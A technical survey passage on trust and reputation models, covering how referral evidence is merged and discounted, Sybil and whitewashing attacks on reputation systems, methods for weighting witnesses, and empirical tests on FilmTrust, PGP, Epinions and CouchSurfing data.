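Muller's thesis evaluates longer chains starting from A's end. A uses B's record with D to form an opinion of D's honesty, and the mean of that opinion becomes the weight on D's report. If every agent on a chain has had eight good experiences of the next and no bad ones, A's estimate of honesty is 0.9 for the first agent, 0.86 for the second and 0.84 for the third, and further links never take it below 0.83. Trust hardly fades along the chain, as with evidence discounting from the near end. One reason is that A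 initially gives every stranger an even chance of being honest, which is generous in an open market. The weight on a witness therefore stays near one half even when A learns nothing from the referrers. The thesis doesn't cover the case where B forwards a view of P that it derived from D, because it requires each report to be a record of direct experience.

### Limits on any model that merges and discounts

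The results so far concern beta distributions. Muller (2023), in *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling*, a paper for the IFIP trust management conference in Amsterdam, asks whether any trust model can merge evidence and discount reports without contradicting itself. A behaviour in this paper is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An agent's belief is a set of relative likelihoods for the behaviours that another agent might have. A trust model is belief-consistent if its users can match every opinion in the model to a belief so that:

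- The trust value of an opinion equals the probability of a good action under the matching belief.
- When A observes an action, the odds between any two behaviours change in proportion to how probable each behaviour made the action. This is Bayes' rule.
- The less A trusts the source of a claim, the less the claim can count against any behaviour.

A model that fails this test gives A opinions that no single set of beliefs could justify. The opinions can still be inaccurate if the model passes, since A's beliefs can be coherent and wrong.

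Muller first considers models that store only a trust value and no uncertainty. Such a model should preserve order, meaning that if A trusts P no more than Q, this should still hold after A receives the same new evidence about each. Muller proves that a belief-consistent model can preserve order only if it allows for at most two behaviours.

For example, suppose carriers deliver 10%, 50% or 90% of crates intact, and A considers the three types equally likely. A's trust is then 0.5 both in an unknown carrier and in one that has delivered 20 crates intact and lost 20, which is almost certainly of the middle type. If each carrier now delivers three crates intact, A's trust in the unknown one rises to 0.84, while its trust in the other stays at 0.5. A model that stored only the trust value would have to give both carriers the same update.

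The problem disappears if there are only two types of carrier, one that delivers 10% of the time and one that delivers 90%. The trust value then determines the odds between the types, and a record of 20 good and 20 bad deliveries leaves those odds even, as does no record. After three good deliveries, A's trust in both carriers is 0.90. But this model is too crude for most markets, and it caps A's trust at 0.9 however well a carrier performs.

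A weaker version of the rule says only that opinions with equal trust values must stay equal after the same new evidence. With finitely many behaviours, a designer could evade it by choosing starting likelihoods so that different beliefs never give exactly the same trust value. The trust value's last digits then encode the amount of evidence. Muller uses the stronger rule about order to exclude this trick.

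A model that stores uncertainty avoids this result, and merging evidence pairs is belief-consistent, as the beta distribution shows. Muller's main theorem concerns models that also discount reports. It states that no such model can be belief-consistent, except one that allows only a single behaviour and so never learns, if uncertainty follows four axioms:

- A is most uncertain when it has no evidence.
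- Merging another opinion into A's never makes A more uncertain.
- The more A trusts a source, the less uncertain its report leaves A.
- The more uncertain a source's claim is, the more uncertain it leaves A.

*A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* only sketches the proof. A collects reports from many trusted witnesses, one for every possible sequence of good and bad actions of a given length. With a suitable choice of how far A trusts each witness, these conflicting reports balance out, and the product of their curves comes as close as desired to the curve for no evidence. A ends up back at maximum uncertainty, even though each report should have reduced its uncertainty or left it unchanged.

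The sketch treats a flat opinion curve as equivalent to having no evidence, but belief-consistency doesn't require this. A model could store the curve together with a count of the reports behind it, giving less weight to reports from less trusted sources, and calculate uncertainty from the count alone. The curve could then become flat while uncertainty kept falling. Such a model appears to satisfy all four axioms and to be belief-consistent, so the theorem seems to need the further assumption that uncertainty depends only on the belief. Even with random lies, the mixtures never become exactly flat after a finite number of reports, so the argument also needs uncertainty to change smoothly as the curve approaches the flat line.

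Muller considers the axiom about merging the most open to question, because two confident but opposite reports could reasonably leave A more uncertain. Muller still defends it, arguing that uncertainty here means not knowing how an agent behaves, and that merging increases the number of observations. Wang and Singh had already given up this axiom by defining certainty as the share of the area that evidence moves, a measure that conflicting evidence can lower.

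Their measure also works well for the mixture for random lies. If A considers a report honest with probability p, the mixture differs from the flat line by p times as much as the report's own curve does at every x, so its certainty is exactly p times the report's. Opinion discounting reduces certainty in the same way, with the belief b₁ in place of p. An agent that stores whole curves can therefore be belief-consistent and still measure uncertainty sensibly, if it allows conflicting reports to make it less certain.

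Most trust models try to avoid storing whole curves. Muller conjectures that no belief-consistent model can represent every opinion by a fixed-length list of numbers, however long, but has no proof.

Muller's last theorem shows that a small error in an approximate model can grow without limit. Suppose two models give A slightly different curves for P, one a little higher near x = 0.15 and the other a little higher near x = 0.8. A receives a huge number of reports that leave only these two regions plausible. The small difference between the curves then decides how far A trusts P. If P vouches strongly for another provider that a different witness condemns, A can end up trusting that provider under one model and distrusting it under the other. Muller considers such a network unlikely in practice and expects that good models for practical purposes exist.

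## Dishonest referrers, invented witnesses and false identities

The dishonest witnesses considered so far lie at random or out of fixed habit, but a witness with something to gain will choose the lie that benefits them most. Suppose carrier P pays referrer B to win A's business. B can exaggerate, invent witnesses who all praise P, or register under a hundred names and send A a recommendation from each. The damage depends on the operators A uses.

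### How much one referrer can add

Wang and Singh prove a limit for opinion discounting. A merges everything that arrives through B and then discounts the total once by b₀, its belief in B. The theorem caps the evidence A ends up with, however many witnesses B produces. The proof has three steps:

1. The belief and disbelief in the merged report add up to at most 1. Discounting multiplies both by b₀, so A's certainty about P is at most b₀.
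2. For a fixed number of experiences, Wang and Singh's certainty is lowest when half are good and half are bad.
3. Certainty rises with the number of experiences. A therefore can't end up with more evidence than an evenly mixed record whose certainty is exactly b₀.

In their example, B claims to know 100 witnesses who have each had a million good experiences with P. The table shows how many experiences this lie is worth to A. The second column uses Wang and Singh's map from evidence to opinions, and the third uses Jøsang's. The fourth gives the theorem's limit, which a referrer can approach only by reporting equal numbers of good and bad experiences.

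| A's belief in B | Lie, Wang and Singh's map | Lie, Jøsang's map | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 18 | 810 |
| 0.99 | 760 | 198 | 130,000 |

Wang and Singh print 91 where the number should be 760. Their formula gives 91 good experiences a certainty of only 0.94, so 91 corresponds to a belief of 0.94. The correction matters because the limit rises steeply as belief approaches 1.

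The fourth column shows a weakness that does not appear in the example. Suppose a rival pays B to discredit P, A's belief in B is 0.9, and A already has a fully trusted record of 100 good shipments with P. If B invents a huge record of nothing but failures, it counts as 46 bad shipments, and A's estimate for P falls from 0.99 to 0.68. If the invented record instead has one good shipment in ten, it counts as about 29 good and 260 bad shipments, and the estimate falls to 0.33. The milder accusation does more harm because mixed evidence is less certain under this measure, so more of it fits under the same limit. Jøsang's map avoids this by capping the total at 18 experiences whatever the mix, so the worst B can do is report only failures.

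The limit also restricts only the amount of evidence, not its direction. If B passes on an honest witness's 29 bad shipments together with 100 million invented good ones, the merged report is almost entirely good and the honest witness's warning is lost. The limit holds only if A merges the reports before discounting them, since otherwise it applies separately to each invented witness.

### Safeguard or defect

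Škorić and colleagues regard this ceiling as a defect, and it certainly wastes evidence when B is honest. When A has only good evidence about B, they calculate the ceiling as a quarter of the amount of that evidence, but it should equal the full amount. The error arises because their derivation uses 1/u = 1 + 2p + 2n for a record of p good and n bad experiences, whereas their own map gives 1/u = 1 + p/2 + n/2.

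Discounting turns an endless good record from B into the opinion (b₀, 0, 1 − b₀), which corresponds to 2b₀/(1 − b₀) good experiences. This is the correct limit on what B can add. If A has had p good and n bad experiences of B's reports, the limit is 2p/(n + 2), which is p when n is zero. Bad reports lower it sharply, so a referrer with 400 good reports can add up to 400 experiences if it has no bad ones, but at most 2.6 if it has 300.

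Evidence discounting doesn't limit how much evidence A can receive through one referrer. At a belief of 0.25, the lie about 100 witnesses counts as 25 million good experiences. Even if a witness whom A fully trusts has lost 10,000 crates with P, A's estimate for P is still 0.9996. A could cap the total it accepts through any one referrer, but two reports that each fit under the cap may exceed it together. Merging reports before and after discounting would then no longer always give the same result, and that agreement was one of the main reasons for discounting evidence.

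Whether A should use a ceiling depends, as does its choice of discounting rule, on whether it suspects B of inventing whole records or only of making occasional mistakes. An attacker can choose its method, and it will invent whole records if A's rule lets them through. In an open market, the ceiling therefore seems worth having despite its drawbacks. Škorić and colleagues leave slander, self-promotion and false identities to future work.

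### One attacker under many names

Wang and Singh also consider 100 witnesses who come through 100 different referrers, each of whom A trusts equally. The limits on the referrers now add up, so at a belief of 0.9 the same claims count as 4,600 good experiences instead of 46. This is correct if the referrers are separate agents, but if one agent runs all of them, it gets 100 times the limit for a single referrer. Creating false identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack.

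Opinion discounting offers some protection against invented witnesses, because a new name starts with no belief and its reports count for nothing. Rules that give strangers the benefit of the doubt lack this protection. With a base rate of ½, discounting by expected trust counts a stranger's report of an endless good record as two good experiences, so 100 new names can add 200. If an attacker can create names without limit, any weight above zero for strangers lets it create as much evidence as it likes.

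An attacker can also approach A through someone A trusts. Suppose an honest referrer, C, trusts 100 of the attacker's names at 0.9 each, and A trusts C at 0.9. Merged at C, the invented reports are worth 4,600 good experiences. A then discounts them by its belief in C, reducing them to at most 46. If A groups reports by neighbour, the attacker's influence therefore depends on how many of A's neighbours it has fooled, rather than how many names it uses.

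A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Evidence-Based Subjective Logic and Sybil-resistance*, reports a similar pattern for the repeated calculation that Škorić and colleagues built on evidence discounting. The post reimplements the algorithm and simulates a group of false identities attached to a well-connected honest network. The group's reputation grew only in proportion to the number of honest agents it convinced. However, evidence discounting doesn't limit how much each convinced agent lets through, so the damage from just one can be 25 million experiences.

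Other forum users raised bribery, which limits on identities don't prevent, because an attacker that can buy honest agents' ratings doesn't need false names. The author suggested counting only ratings that come with proof of a real transaction, such as a passenger's location during a ride. Another user replied that passengers could still prove to a buyer how they had voted, and so sell their ratings.

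### Which ways of combining paths resist false identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the shape of the trust graph and not on who the agents are. The reason can be seen from a simple attack. Suppose agent X ranks below agent Y:

1. X creates a false copy of every other agent in the network, including Y, with copies of all their trust in one another.
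2. The new network consists of two identical halves that meet at X.
3. Swapping the halves leaves the shape unchanged, so a symmetric function must give Y and its copy the same score.

X now controls an identity that ranks as high as Y. Loiseau's (2016) lecture slides in *Network Economics* give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function can protect the ranking even if X can add only one identity.

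If A calculates trust from its own standpoint, the attack fails, because the copied half contains a copy of A but not A itself. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls this full personalisation necessary for resistance, but it isn't sufficient. EigenTrust breaks the symmetry by giving a few chosen peers a fixed share of the trust in every round, but a pair of false identities can still trap the trust that flows in. Suppose X gives all its trust to a second identity, which gives all its trust back to X. If the chosen peers' share is 0.15 and honest peers keep sending X the same amount, X's score rises to 1/(1 − 0.85²), or 3.6, times what it was. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, describe the same attack on PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, even in a version that starts from one agent's standpoint.

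Personal methods differ in how they treat overlapping paths. Adding trust across paths fails because every path to the attacker's identities crosses the same few edges of genuine trust, and the sum counts those edges once per path. Two other methods avoid this repeated counting.

A multiplies trust along each path to an agent and scores the agent by its strongest path, the one with the largest product. Suppose Y scores higher than X. Then Y's strongest path can't run through X, because multiplying by numbers no greater than 1 would leave Y with at most X's score. X therefore can't weaken that path by changing whom it trusts, and none of X's identities can score higher than X did alone. Loiseau lists the same guarantees for PathRank, which ranks agents by the shortest path from a fixed starting agent, counting edges of higher trust as shorter. In that terminology, PathRank is value-sybilproof,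 meaning that false identities can't raise the attacker's score, and rank-sybilproof, meaning that they can't move the attacker past anyone in the ranking.

In the **maximum flow** method, A treats trust on each edge as the capacity of a pipe, and an agent's score is the most that could flow to it from A through the whole network. Separate paths add up, but paths that share an edge must share its capacity. No identity that X creates can receive more than flows into X from outside, however many X creates.

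Maximum flow doesn't protect the ranking, however. Suppose A trusts X at 3 and Y at 2, and X trusts Y at 2. X's score is 3 and Y's is 4, because Y receives 2 directly and 2 through X. X then splits into two identities. One keeps A's trust, and the other keeps the rating of Y but is trusted by no one. Y's score falls to 2, below X's 3. Loiseau therefore calls maximum flow value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof. Stannat and colleagues call it both, arguing that no false identity can score more than the attacker, but this supports only the claim about values. The claim about ranks would hold if X could not withdraw its rating of Y.

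The two methods also use different information. Under the strongest-path rule, a second referrer who agrees with the first adds nothing, whereas under the model of random lies, a second independent referrer raised A's estimate from 0.72 to 0.88. Maximum flow counts the second referrer, but in its basic form it measures only how much trust can reach P, so it can't include a witness's report that P lost half its crates.

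### What resistance costs

Limiting each identity's score doesn't limit their combined gain. With maximum flow, X can pass its full score of 3 to each of a hundred false identities. This gives X no advantage if A wants the single best carrier. But if A does favours for anyone who scores at least 3, as file-sharing programs do for cooperative users, X gets a hundred favours instead of one.

Stannat and colleagues study this problem in networks where agents do work for one another. They build on a proof by Sven Seuken and David Parkes that attackers can always profit if a personal method meets three reasonable requirements. Agents' names must not matter, agents with no connections must not affect anyone's score, and a path of trust must earn the agent at its end some credit. The attack runs as follows:

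1. X does some work for A, so A trusts X.
2. If a real stranger did work for X, A would learn of it and give the stranger some credit.
3. X creates a false identity and reports that it has done the same work. Since names don't matter, A gives it the same credit.
4. The false identity uses the credit to get work from A.

Seuken and Parkes concluded that the attacker gains work without doing any. Stannat and colleagues reply that X did some work, because A would otherwise have had no reason to listen to it. Once that work is counted, the three requirements no longer guarantee that an attack with unlimited returns exists, and Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction. Stannat and colleagues use a looser standard, under which a method is acceptable if an attacker must do unlimited work to get unlimited work from the network.

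Resnick and Sami (2009), in *Sybilproof transitive trust protocols*, treat trust as a balance. Each party keeps a trust account for every other party and deals directly with someone if the balance would cover the loss from a bad transaction. If the balance is too low, the two can deal through a chain of such accounts. A hundred false identities that draw on one account can't take more than it holds, so creating more of them doesn't let someone collect repeated favours beyond that limit.

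Resnick and Sami prove that some friction is unavoidable when trust passes through others in this way. Suppose A gains 10 from a good delivery and rewards every agent on the chain with 10 more in trust. An attacker who controls all ten agents on a chain gets 100 in trust for 10 in real service, and can then cheat A for 100. To prevent this, A has to limit the total reward for the chain to what it gained. This limit is one source of friction, because an honest referrer gets credit only if the provider gets less.

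A reputation system can also charge for each new identity. Loiseau's slides, which are based on the textbook chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011), describe the threat of whitewashing, in which an agent cheats and then returns under a new name. Loiseau illustrates it with a repeated game in which two honest partners earn 1 each per round, and a cheat earns 2 from an honest partner. A whitewasher gains an extra 1 each time, so an entry fee slightly above 1 makes cheating unprofitable. The fee also makes a hundred false names cost a hundred times as much as one, but honest newcomers have to pay it too.

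### Learning which witnesses to believe

Whatever limits A sets, it still needs to know how much to trust each witness. With Yu and Singh's 2003 method for detecting deception, A learns this from results. A gives every witness a weight, predicts P's behaviour from the weighted reports, and then deals with P. Afterwards it lowers the weight of each witness whose report was wrong, with larger reductions for larger errors.

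Suppose a completely wrong report halves a witness's weight, and 100 liars and one honest witness all start at 1. After seven deals, the liars' combined weight is 100/128, so the honest witness outweighs them. A may have lost seven crates by then, and if the liars change names after each lie, the honest witness never outweighs them. Wang and Singh object that separate weights treat 100 witnesses from one referrer the same as 100 from different referrers.

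TRAVOS, published by Luke Teacy and colleagues in 2006, learns how accurate a witness is for the kind of report it is now making. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bands, for example five of equal width. Suppose B reports on P, and its record gives an estimate between 0.8 and 1. The method then works as follows:

1. A looks up the earlier occasions when B's estimate for some provider fell in the same band, and counts how A's own dealings with those providers turned out.
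2. A forms a beta distribution from these outcomes. The area of this distribution that lies within the band is B's weight, ρ.
3. A moves the average of B's reported distribution towards ½ and its standard deviation towards that of the flat line. At ρ = 1 nothing changes, and at ρ = 0 only the flat line remains.
4. A turns the result back into an evidence pair and adds it to the others.

If 18 of those dealings went well and one went badly, ρ is 0.93. If three went well and five went badly, ρ is 0.003, and A practically ignores B's praise. TRAVOS also limits how much any report can count, so at a weight of 0.93, a report of a million good experiences counts as about 79 good and 2 bad.

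But a complete stranger gets a weight of 0.2, the width of one band. A million good experiences reported by a stranger become 1.1 good and 0.4 bad, and a hundred such strangers give A an estimate of 0.73 for a carrier nobody has used. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) tested several methods in a simulated market with two dominant sellers, one honest and one not, and found that TRAVOS was not completely robust against Sybil attacks. Early on, a buyer and an adviser have few sellers in common, so the buyer has little to compare the adviser's reports with. TRAVOS became more effective as transactions accumulated. BRS, which relies on a majority rule, was completely vulnerable, since an attacker can create enough false identities to form the majority. iCLUB worked only some of the time. A buyer could learn from its own dealings to stay with one of the two sellers,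 but it still relied on the attackers' reports to judge the other.

BLADE, which Kevin Regan, Pascal Poupart and Robin Cohen published in 2006, lets A learn what a witness's reports mean, whereas Yu and Singh's weights and TRAVOS can only reduce a bad witness's influence. A estimates how likely the witness is to give each rating to a good provider and to a bad one, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose B has praised nine out of ten carriers that A found bad, and only one out of ten that A found good. If A gives a new carrier a 50% chance of being good, B's praise should lower that to 10%. The method also works for a witness with unusual tastes. It fails when B changes how it reports, and a strategic witness that knows A reverses its reports can exploit this weakness.

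HABIT, which Teacy and colleagues published in 2012, models A's and the witnesses' experiences with all providers together, as draws from one joint distribution. A witness's report on a new provider shifts A's estimate if the witness's past experiences have tracked A's, and has little effect if they have been unrelated. A doesn't need a separate rule for discounting reports, and when it has no useful witness it can fall back on how providers have generally behaved. But like TRAVOS, HABIT needs a set of providers that both A and the witness have used.

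### Discounting for disagreement

Some methods, such as majority filters and trust revision, need no track record. They lower a witness's weight when its report disagrees with the other reports or with A's own experience. Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) call this endogenous discounting and argue that it is a mistake. If A merges reports by multiplying their curves, the multiplication already compares each report with everything else A knows, so also lowering a witness's weight for disagreement counts the same conflict twice.

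For example, suppose D reports four good shipments and one bad, E reports one good and four bad, and A thinks each has an 80% chance of being honest. If lies are random, multiplying the curves lowers each witness's chance of being honest to 65%, which already fully accounts for the conflict between the reports. If A then discounts both reports using the 65% figure and merges them again, the chance falls to 51%, even though A has no new evidence against either witness. Further rounds would keep lowering it.

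The objection doesn't apply to weights that A has learned from earlier reports on other providers, because the outcomes with those providers are separate evidence. It is also weaker against methods that add evidence, because addition ignores conflict and an adjustment for disagreement accounts for it, though crudely. The objection doesn't cover fifty witnesses run by one agent, since Muller and colleagues assume that witnesses don't collude.

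### Paying witnesses to be honest

A central body could also make honesty profitable. In the peer-prediction method, which Loiseau sets out, the body pays each witness according to how well that witness's report predicts another's. Rewarding agreement alone would not work, because a buyer who had a bad experience with a seller known to be good would expect others to report good experiences, and would therefore hide the bad one.

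In Loiseau's example, half of all products are of high quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A buyer should therefore put the chance that another buyer had a good experience at 71% after a good experience and 54% after a bad one. The central body calculates this chance from the buyer's report. It then pays the buyer the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other buyer reported, plus a constant to keep payments positive. If the other buyer is honest, an honest report earns the most on average. After a good experience, the average payment before the constant is −0.60 for an honest report and −0.67 for a false one.

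Honest reporting isn't the only stable outcome, however. If everyone always reports a good experience, nobody gains by deviating. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely, but two buyers do better under it, each getting −0.34 rather than the honest average of −0.63. Separate buyers might not settle on it, but an attacker that controls both identities can choose it. The method also needs a central body that knows how common good products are, and referral networks exist partly to avoid needing one.

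### Signed records between software agents

Current work applies these ideas to software agents that deal with one another on their owners' behalf. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft internet specification from June, computes trust scores from signed records of past interactions. Each party to an interaction contributes half of the record, and matching halves form an edge in the graph. An agent cannot invent an interaction with an honest agent, because it would need the honest agent's half. But two false identities can sign any number of records with each other, so signatures alone do not prevent Sybil attacks.

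The draft therefore computes how well an agent is connected using either maximum flow or MeritRank, which uses random walks from the asking agent's standpoint. It multiplies the result by scores for the integrity of the agent's record and the diversity of its interactions. A zero for any of the three makes the whole score zero, so an agent with no connection to the asking agent scores zero, however long and varied its record. But multiplying can weaken the protection that maximum flow gives. If diversity means the number of different partners, an attacker that already has some genuine trust can raise its diversity, and so its score, with false partners.

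Under the draft, an agent can also replace its cryptographic key through a procedure that involves both parties, so changing keys need not mean starting over. It can delegate authority to another agent by splitting its budget, and revoke the delegation later. This resembles the trust accounts of Resnick and Sami, since dividing a fixed sum among more names doesn't increase it. Agents can also log their own actions when no other party is there to sign. Such a log can show that nobody has altered the entries since they were written, but A still has only the agent's word that they were true.

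## How well the operators predict trust in real networks

Probability theory and imagined attacks can expose a bad operator, but they can't show how people actually pass trust along. To find out, researchers use networks whose members have stated how much they trust one another. The usual test, which Hang and colleagues took over from Yarden Katz and Jennifer Golbeck, works as follows:

1. Choose two members, A and X, where A has stated a degree of trust in X.
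2. Remove the edge from A to X.
3. Compute A's trust in X from the remaining paths.
4. Compare the result with A's statement, put the edge back and repeat with another pair.

The test measures how well an operator reproduces opinions that people already hold, whether or not those opinions are right. If everybody overrates X, the operator with the best score will overrate X just as much. In the shipping case, a good score would mean that the operator can predict what A would say about carrier P, but it wouldn't show how many of A's crates will arrive intact.

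The test also uses pairs in which A already knows X and has an opinion of them, whereas referral networks are meant to help strangers. People who know each other tend to have friends in common, while strangers usually have fewer and longer paths between them, so an operator will probably do worse for strangers.

### Turning ratings into evidence

Hang and colleagues used two networks. The film-rating website FilmTrust had 538 users and 1,234 edges, each representing one user's rating of another from 1 to 10. The other network came from Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program whose users vouch for one another's cryptographic keys. Hang and colleagues used a sample of a June 2008 snapshot, which had 39,246 users and 317,979 edges with ratings from 1 to 4. The average PGP rating was close to the default setting, so many users probably never chose a rating.

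Neither network records any experiences, so the researchers had to invent them. Their linear rule treats a rating of 4 out of 10 as four good experiences and six bad ones. Their other rule borrows from the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, which holds that perception grows with the logarithm of a stimulus. For example, if ten good transactions earn a rating of 3, it may take 20 more to earn a 4. With ratings scaled to run from 0 to 1, a rating σ becomes

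(k^(σ/m), k)

where m is the average rating. The constant k depends on P and U, the most and least common ratings, and on n_P and n_U, the number of times each occurs:

k = ln((n_P − n_U)/|P − U| + e)

In FilmTrust, 228 ratings were 0.7 and 26 were 0.2, so k = ln(202/0.5 + e), or 6.01. The average was 0.68.

| Rating | Linear rule | Share of good | Weber–Fechner rule | Share of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
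| 1 | (1, 9) | 0.10 | (1.30, 6.01) | 0.18 |
| 3 | (3, 7) | 0.30 | (2.21, 6.01) | 0.27 |
| 5 | (5, 5) | 0.50 | (3.74, 6.01) | 0.38 |
| 7 | (7, 3) | 0.70 | (6.33, 6.01) | 0.51 |
| 10 | (10, 0) | 1.00 | (13.97, 6.01) | 0.70 |

The Weber–Fechner rule assigns six bad experiences to every edge in FilmTrust, even one with a perfect rating. It turns a rating of 7 into almost evenly mixed evidence, because Hang and colleagues wanted the average rating to have the lowest certainty. But someone who gives a friend 7 out of 10 probably doesn't mean that half of the friend's advice is bad.

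Hang and colleagues tested two concatenation rules, and both did better with the Weber–Fechner conversion than with the linear one. They conclude that it removes some of the subjectivity in the ratings. Part of the improvement probably comes from the conversion placing some ratings closer together, so that the same disagreement counts as a smaller error. For example, ratings of 5 and 9 are 0.40 apart under the linear conversion but 0.26 apart under Weber–Fechner.

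### Results on FilmTrust and PGP

Hang and colleagues measured error in two ways. P-error is the difference between the predicted and actual share of good experiences. B-error is the difference between the predicted and actual beliefs, so it also depends on certainty. If the hidden edge is (7, 3) and the prediction is (70, 30), the P-error is zero, but under Wang and Singh's map the beliefs are 0.33 and 0.54, so the B-error is about 0.2.

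The researchers prefer B-error because it takes certainty into account. But the ten experiences on the hidden edge are not real observations. The linear rule assigns exactly ten to every FilmTrust edge, so B-error partly measures how close a method comes to an amount of evidence the researchers chose.

The test compared CertProp, which uses evidence discounting, with Wang and Singh's opinion discounting. Each was run with three ways of searching for paths:

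- **Shortest:** find the length of the shortest path and use all paths of that length.
- **Fixed:** use all paths of up to seven edges.
- **Selection:** keep only the most trusted path to each witness.

The comparison methods on FilmTrust were TidalTrust and Sunny. TidalTrust, by Golbeck, takes a weighted average over the shortest paths. Sunny, by Ugur Kuter and Golbeck, searches every path and uses random sampling to estimate how confident A can be in the result. On PGP, the comparison method was a naive one that multiplies the shares of good experiences along each path and averages the products.

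The fixed search had the lowest P-errors on FilmTrust with both concatenation rules. The shortest search did about as well as Sunny, and both did better than TidalTrust. On PGP, the naive method did worst, which is unsurprising because multiplying ratings turns doubt about a referrer into a low score for X.

Evidence and opinion discounting had similar P-errors on both networks, but evidence discounting had lower B-errors. Hang and colleagues attribute this to evidence discounting's better concatenation rule. Opinion discounting loses more evidence along a chain, so its beliefs fall further below those of the hidden edges. The result therefore favours evidence discounting only if real opinions contain as much evidence as the conversion gives them.

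Evidence discounting was also much faster. On a laptop of the time, one concatenation took 0.12 milliseconds on average, compared with 133.37 for opinion discounting. For one FilmTrust pair, the search found two paths of two edges and 13 of three, which require 28 concatenations if A computes each path separately. That would take about 3 milliseconds with evidence discounting and nearly 4 seconds with opinion discounting. Opinion discounting is slow mainly because it reverses Wang and Singh's map. With Jøsang's map, it should be about as fast as evidence discounting.

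Hang and colleagues designed selection to prevent double counting, but it did worse than the fixed search on FilmTrust and about as well on PGP. They suggest that people in these networks base trust on impressions, so A may rate X highly just because everybody else does. In that case, ten routes to one admirer of X may be a useful sign of X's popularity. Double counting may still be harmful when the edges record real experiences, because repeated reports of one successful delivery add no new evidence.

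The researchers also drew five samples, each a quarter of the FilmTrust network. Certainty rose with the number of paths, but the P-errors were about the same as on the whole network. Some of that certainty may therefore come from counting the same opinions repeatedly.

### When referrals reach too few witnesses

A 2013 extension of CertProp lets A judge a witness even when no path, or only a weak one, leads to that witness. A compares the witness's ratings of acquaintances they share with its own. Each shared acquaintance adds one experience to A's evidence about the witness, split between good and bad according to how far the two ratings differ. Five shared acquaintances with an average disagreement of 0.2 would give (4, 1), or four good experiences and one bad.

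The extension hardly improved accuracy where referrals already reached nearly all witnesses. On a smaller version of FilmTrust, with 528 users and 823 edges, the extension's root mean squared error (which penalizes large errors more than small ones) was 0.250, against 0.251 for CertProp, 0.281 for TidalTrust and 0.468 for the naive method. An error of 0.25 is a little over two points on FilmTrust's ten-point scale. On Advogato, a site where software developers certify one another's skill, the extension and CertProp both had an error of 0.1875. Referrals missed only 0.21 of the 8.12 witnesses per pair on FilmTrust, and 1.71 of 67.17 on Advogato.

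When the experimenters treated a growing share of the witnesses as unreachable, CertProp's errors grew and the extension's stayed nearly constant. TidalTrust's errors fell because the test used the midpoint of the scale whenever a method had no answer, and that guess was more accurate than TidalTrust's own predictions.

The extension also predicted product ratings on Epinions from the ratings of 1,000 users. Its error was 1.12 stars out of five, against 1.35 for collaborative filtering, a standard method that relies on people with similar tastes. With at most five shared ratings per witness, the errors were 1.25 and 1.50. Of all these experiments, this one is the closest to predicting trust in a referral network, because the hidden edge is a customer's own rating of a product. But it involves no referrals, because its edges run only from customers to products.

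### Distrust in Epinions and CouchSurfing

Epinions also let users mark one another as trusted or blocked. Victor used these marks, which form 840,799 edges among 131,829 users, to test how people treat the opinions of those they distrust. CouchSurfing, where travellers find free places to stay, supplied 2,697,705 edges among 397,471 users. Its users rate one another with labels such as "somewhat trust" and "highly trust", and separately state how well they know each other.

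Victor tested two-edge paths one at a time, wherever the data also held a direct edge between the endpoints. This gave about 11 million cases in Epinions and 6.3 million in CouchSurfing. The error is the difference in trust plus the difference in distrust between the predicted and direct edges, so it runs from 0 to 2. The rules combine degrees along the path by either taking the minimum or multiplying, which give the same result in Epinions because every degree there is 0 or 1.

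| How A treats the referrer's opinion | Epinions | CouchSurfing, minimum | CouchSurfing, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens only to trusted referrers | 0.142 | 0.357 | 0.425 |
| Also accepts warnings from anyone it doesn't distrust | 0.142 | 0.364 | 0.405 |
| Listens to trusted referrers and distrusts an enemy's friends | 0.134 | 0.341 | 0.404 |
| Does the same and also trusts an enemy's enemies | 0.136 | 0.336 | 0.381 |

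The differences in Epinions are small because trust is so common there. When A trusted B and B trusted X, A trusted X in 98.67% of cases, so almost any sensible rule gets these cases right. Victor concludes that rules that actively use distrust do best on both networks, but warns that the results could change once A merges several paths.

The CouchSurfing result depends heavily on how Victor turned the labels into numbers. "Generally trust" became equal degrees of trust and distrust, and "somewhat trust" became three times as much distrust as trust. Users chose "don't trust" in only 0.24% of their statements. After the conversion, excluding statements about people the user doesn't know at all, nearly half contain at least as much distrust as trust.

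Suppose A somewhat trusts B, B highly trusts X, and they all know each other very well. The edges become (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). With the minimum, the rule that trusts an enemy's enemies predicts (0.25, 0.75) for A's opinion of X, which is again "somewhat trust". The rule that listens only to trusted referrers predicts (0.25, 0.25). If A is just cautious and says "somewhat trust" about most people, the enemy rule will be exactly right, although A has no enemies. The data can't distinguish this explanation from Victor's.

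The minimum beat the product for all four rules. This is weaker evidence against multiplying trust along a chain than it seems, because about 70% of the statements are "generally trust" or "highly trust", which favors a rule whose output is close to its inputs. If everyone highly trusts the next person, the minimum predicts "highly trust", while the product predicts lower trust.

### How many steps to follow

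Verbiest, Cornelis and colleagues (2012) then merged several paths in *Trust and Distrust Aggregation Enhanced with Path Length Incorporation*. They hid 10,000 CouchSurfing edges, one at a time, and applied the enemy rule along each path, using the minimum. Paths of two edges gave an answer for 57.46% of the pairs, and paths of up to three edges for 66.83%. Even with the longer paths, a third of the pairs got no answer, although these people knew each other well enough to have exchanged ratings.

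| Paths used | How A merges them | Answers | Average error (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two edges | Ordered weighted average | 57.46% | 0.2893 |
| Up to three edges | Ordered weighted average | 66.83% | 0.2943 |
| Up to three edges | The same, with extra weight on short paths | 66.83% | 0.2886 |
| Only the shortest, up to three edges | Maximum | 66.83% | 0.2896 |

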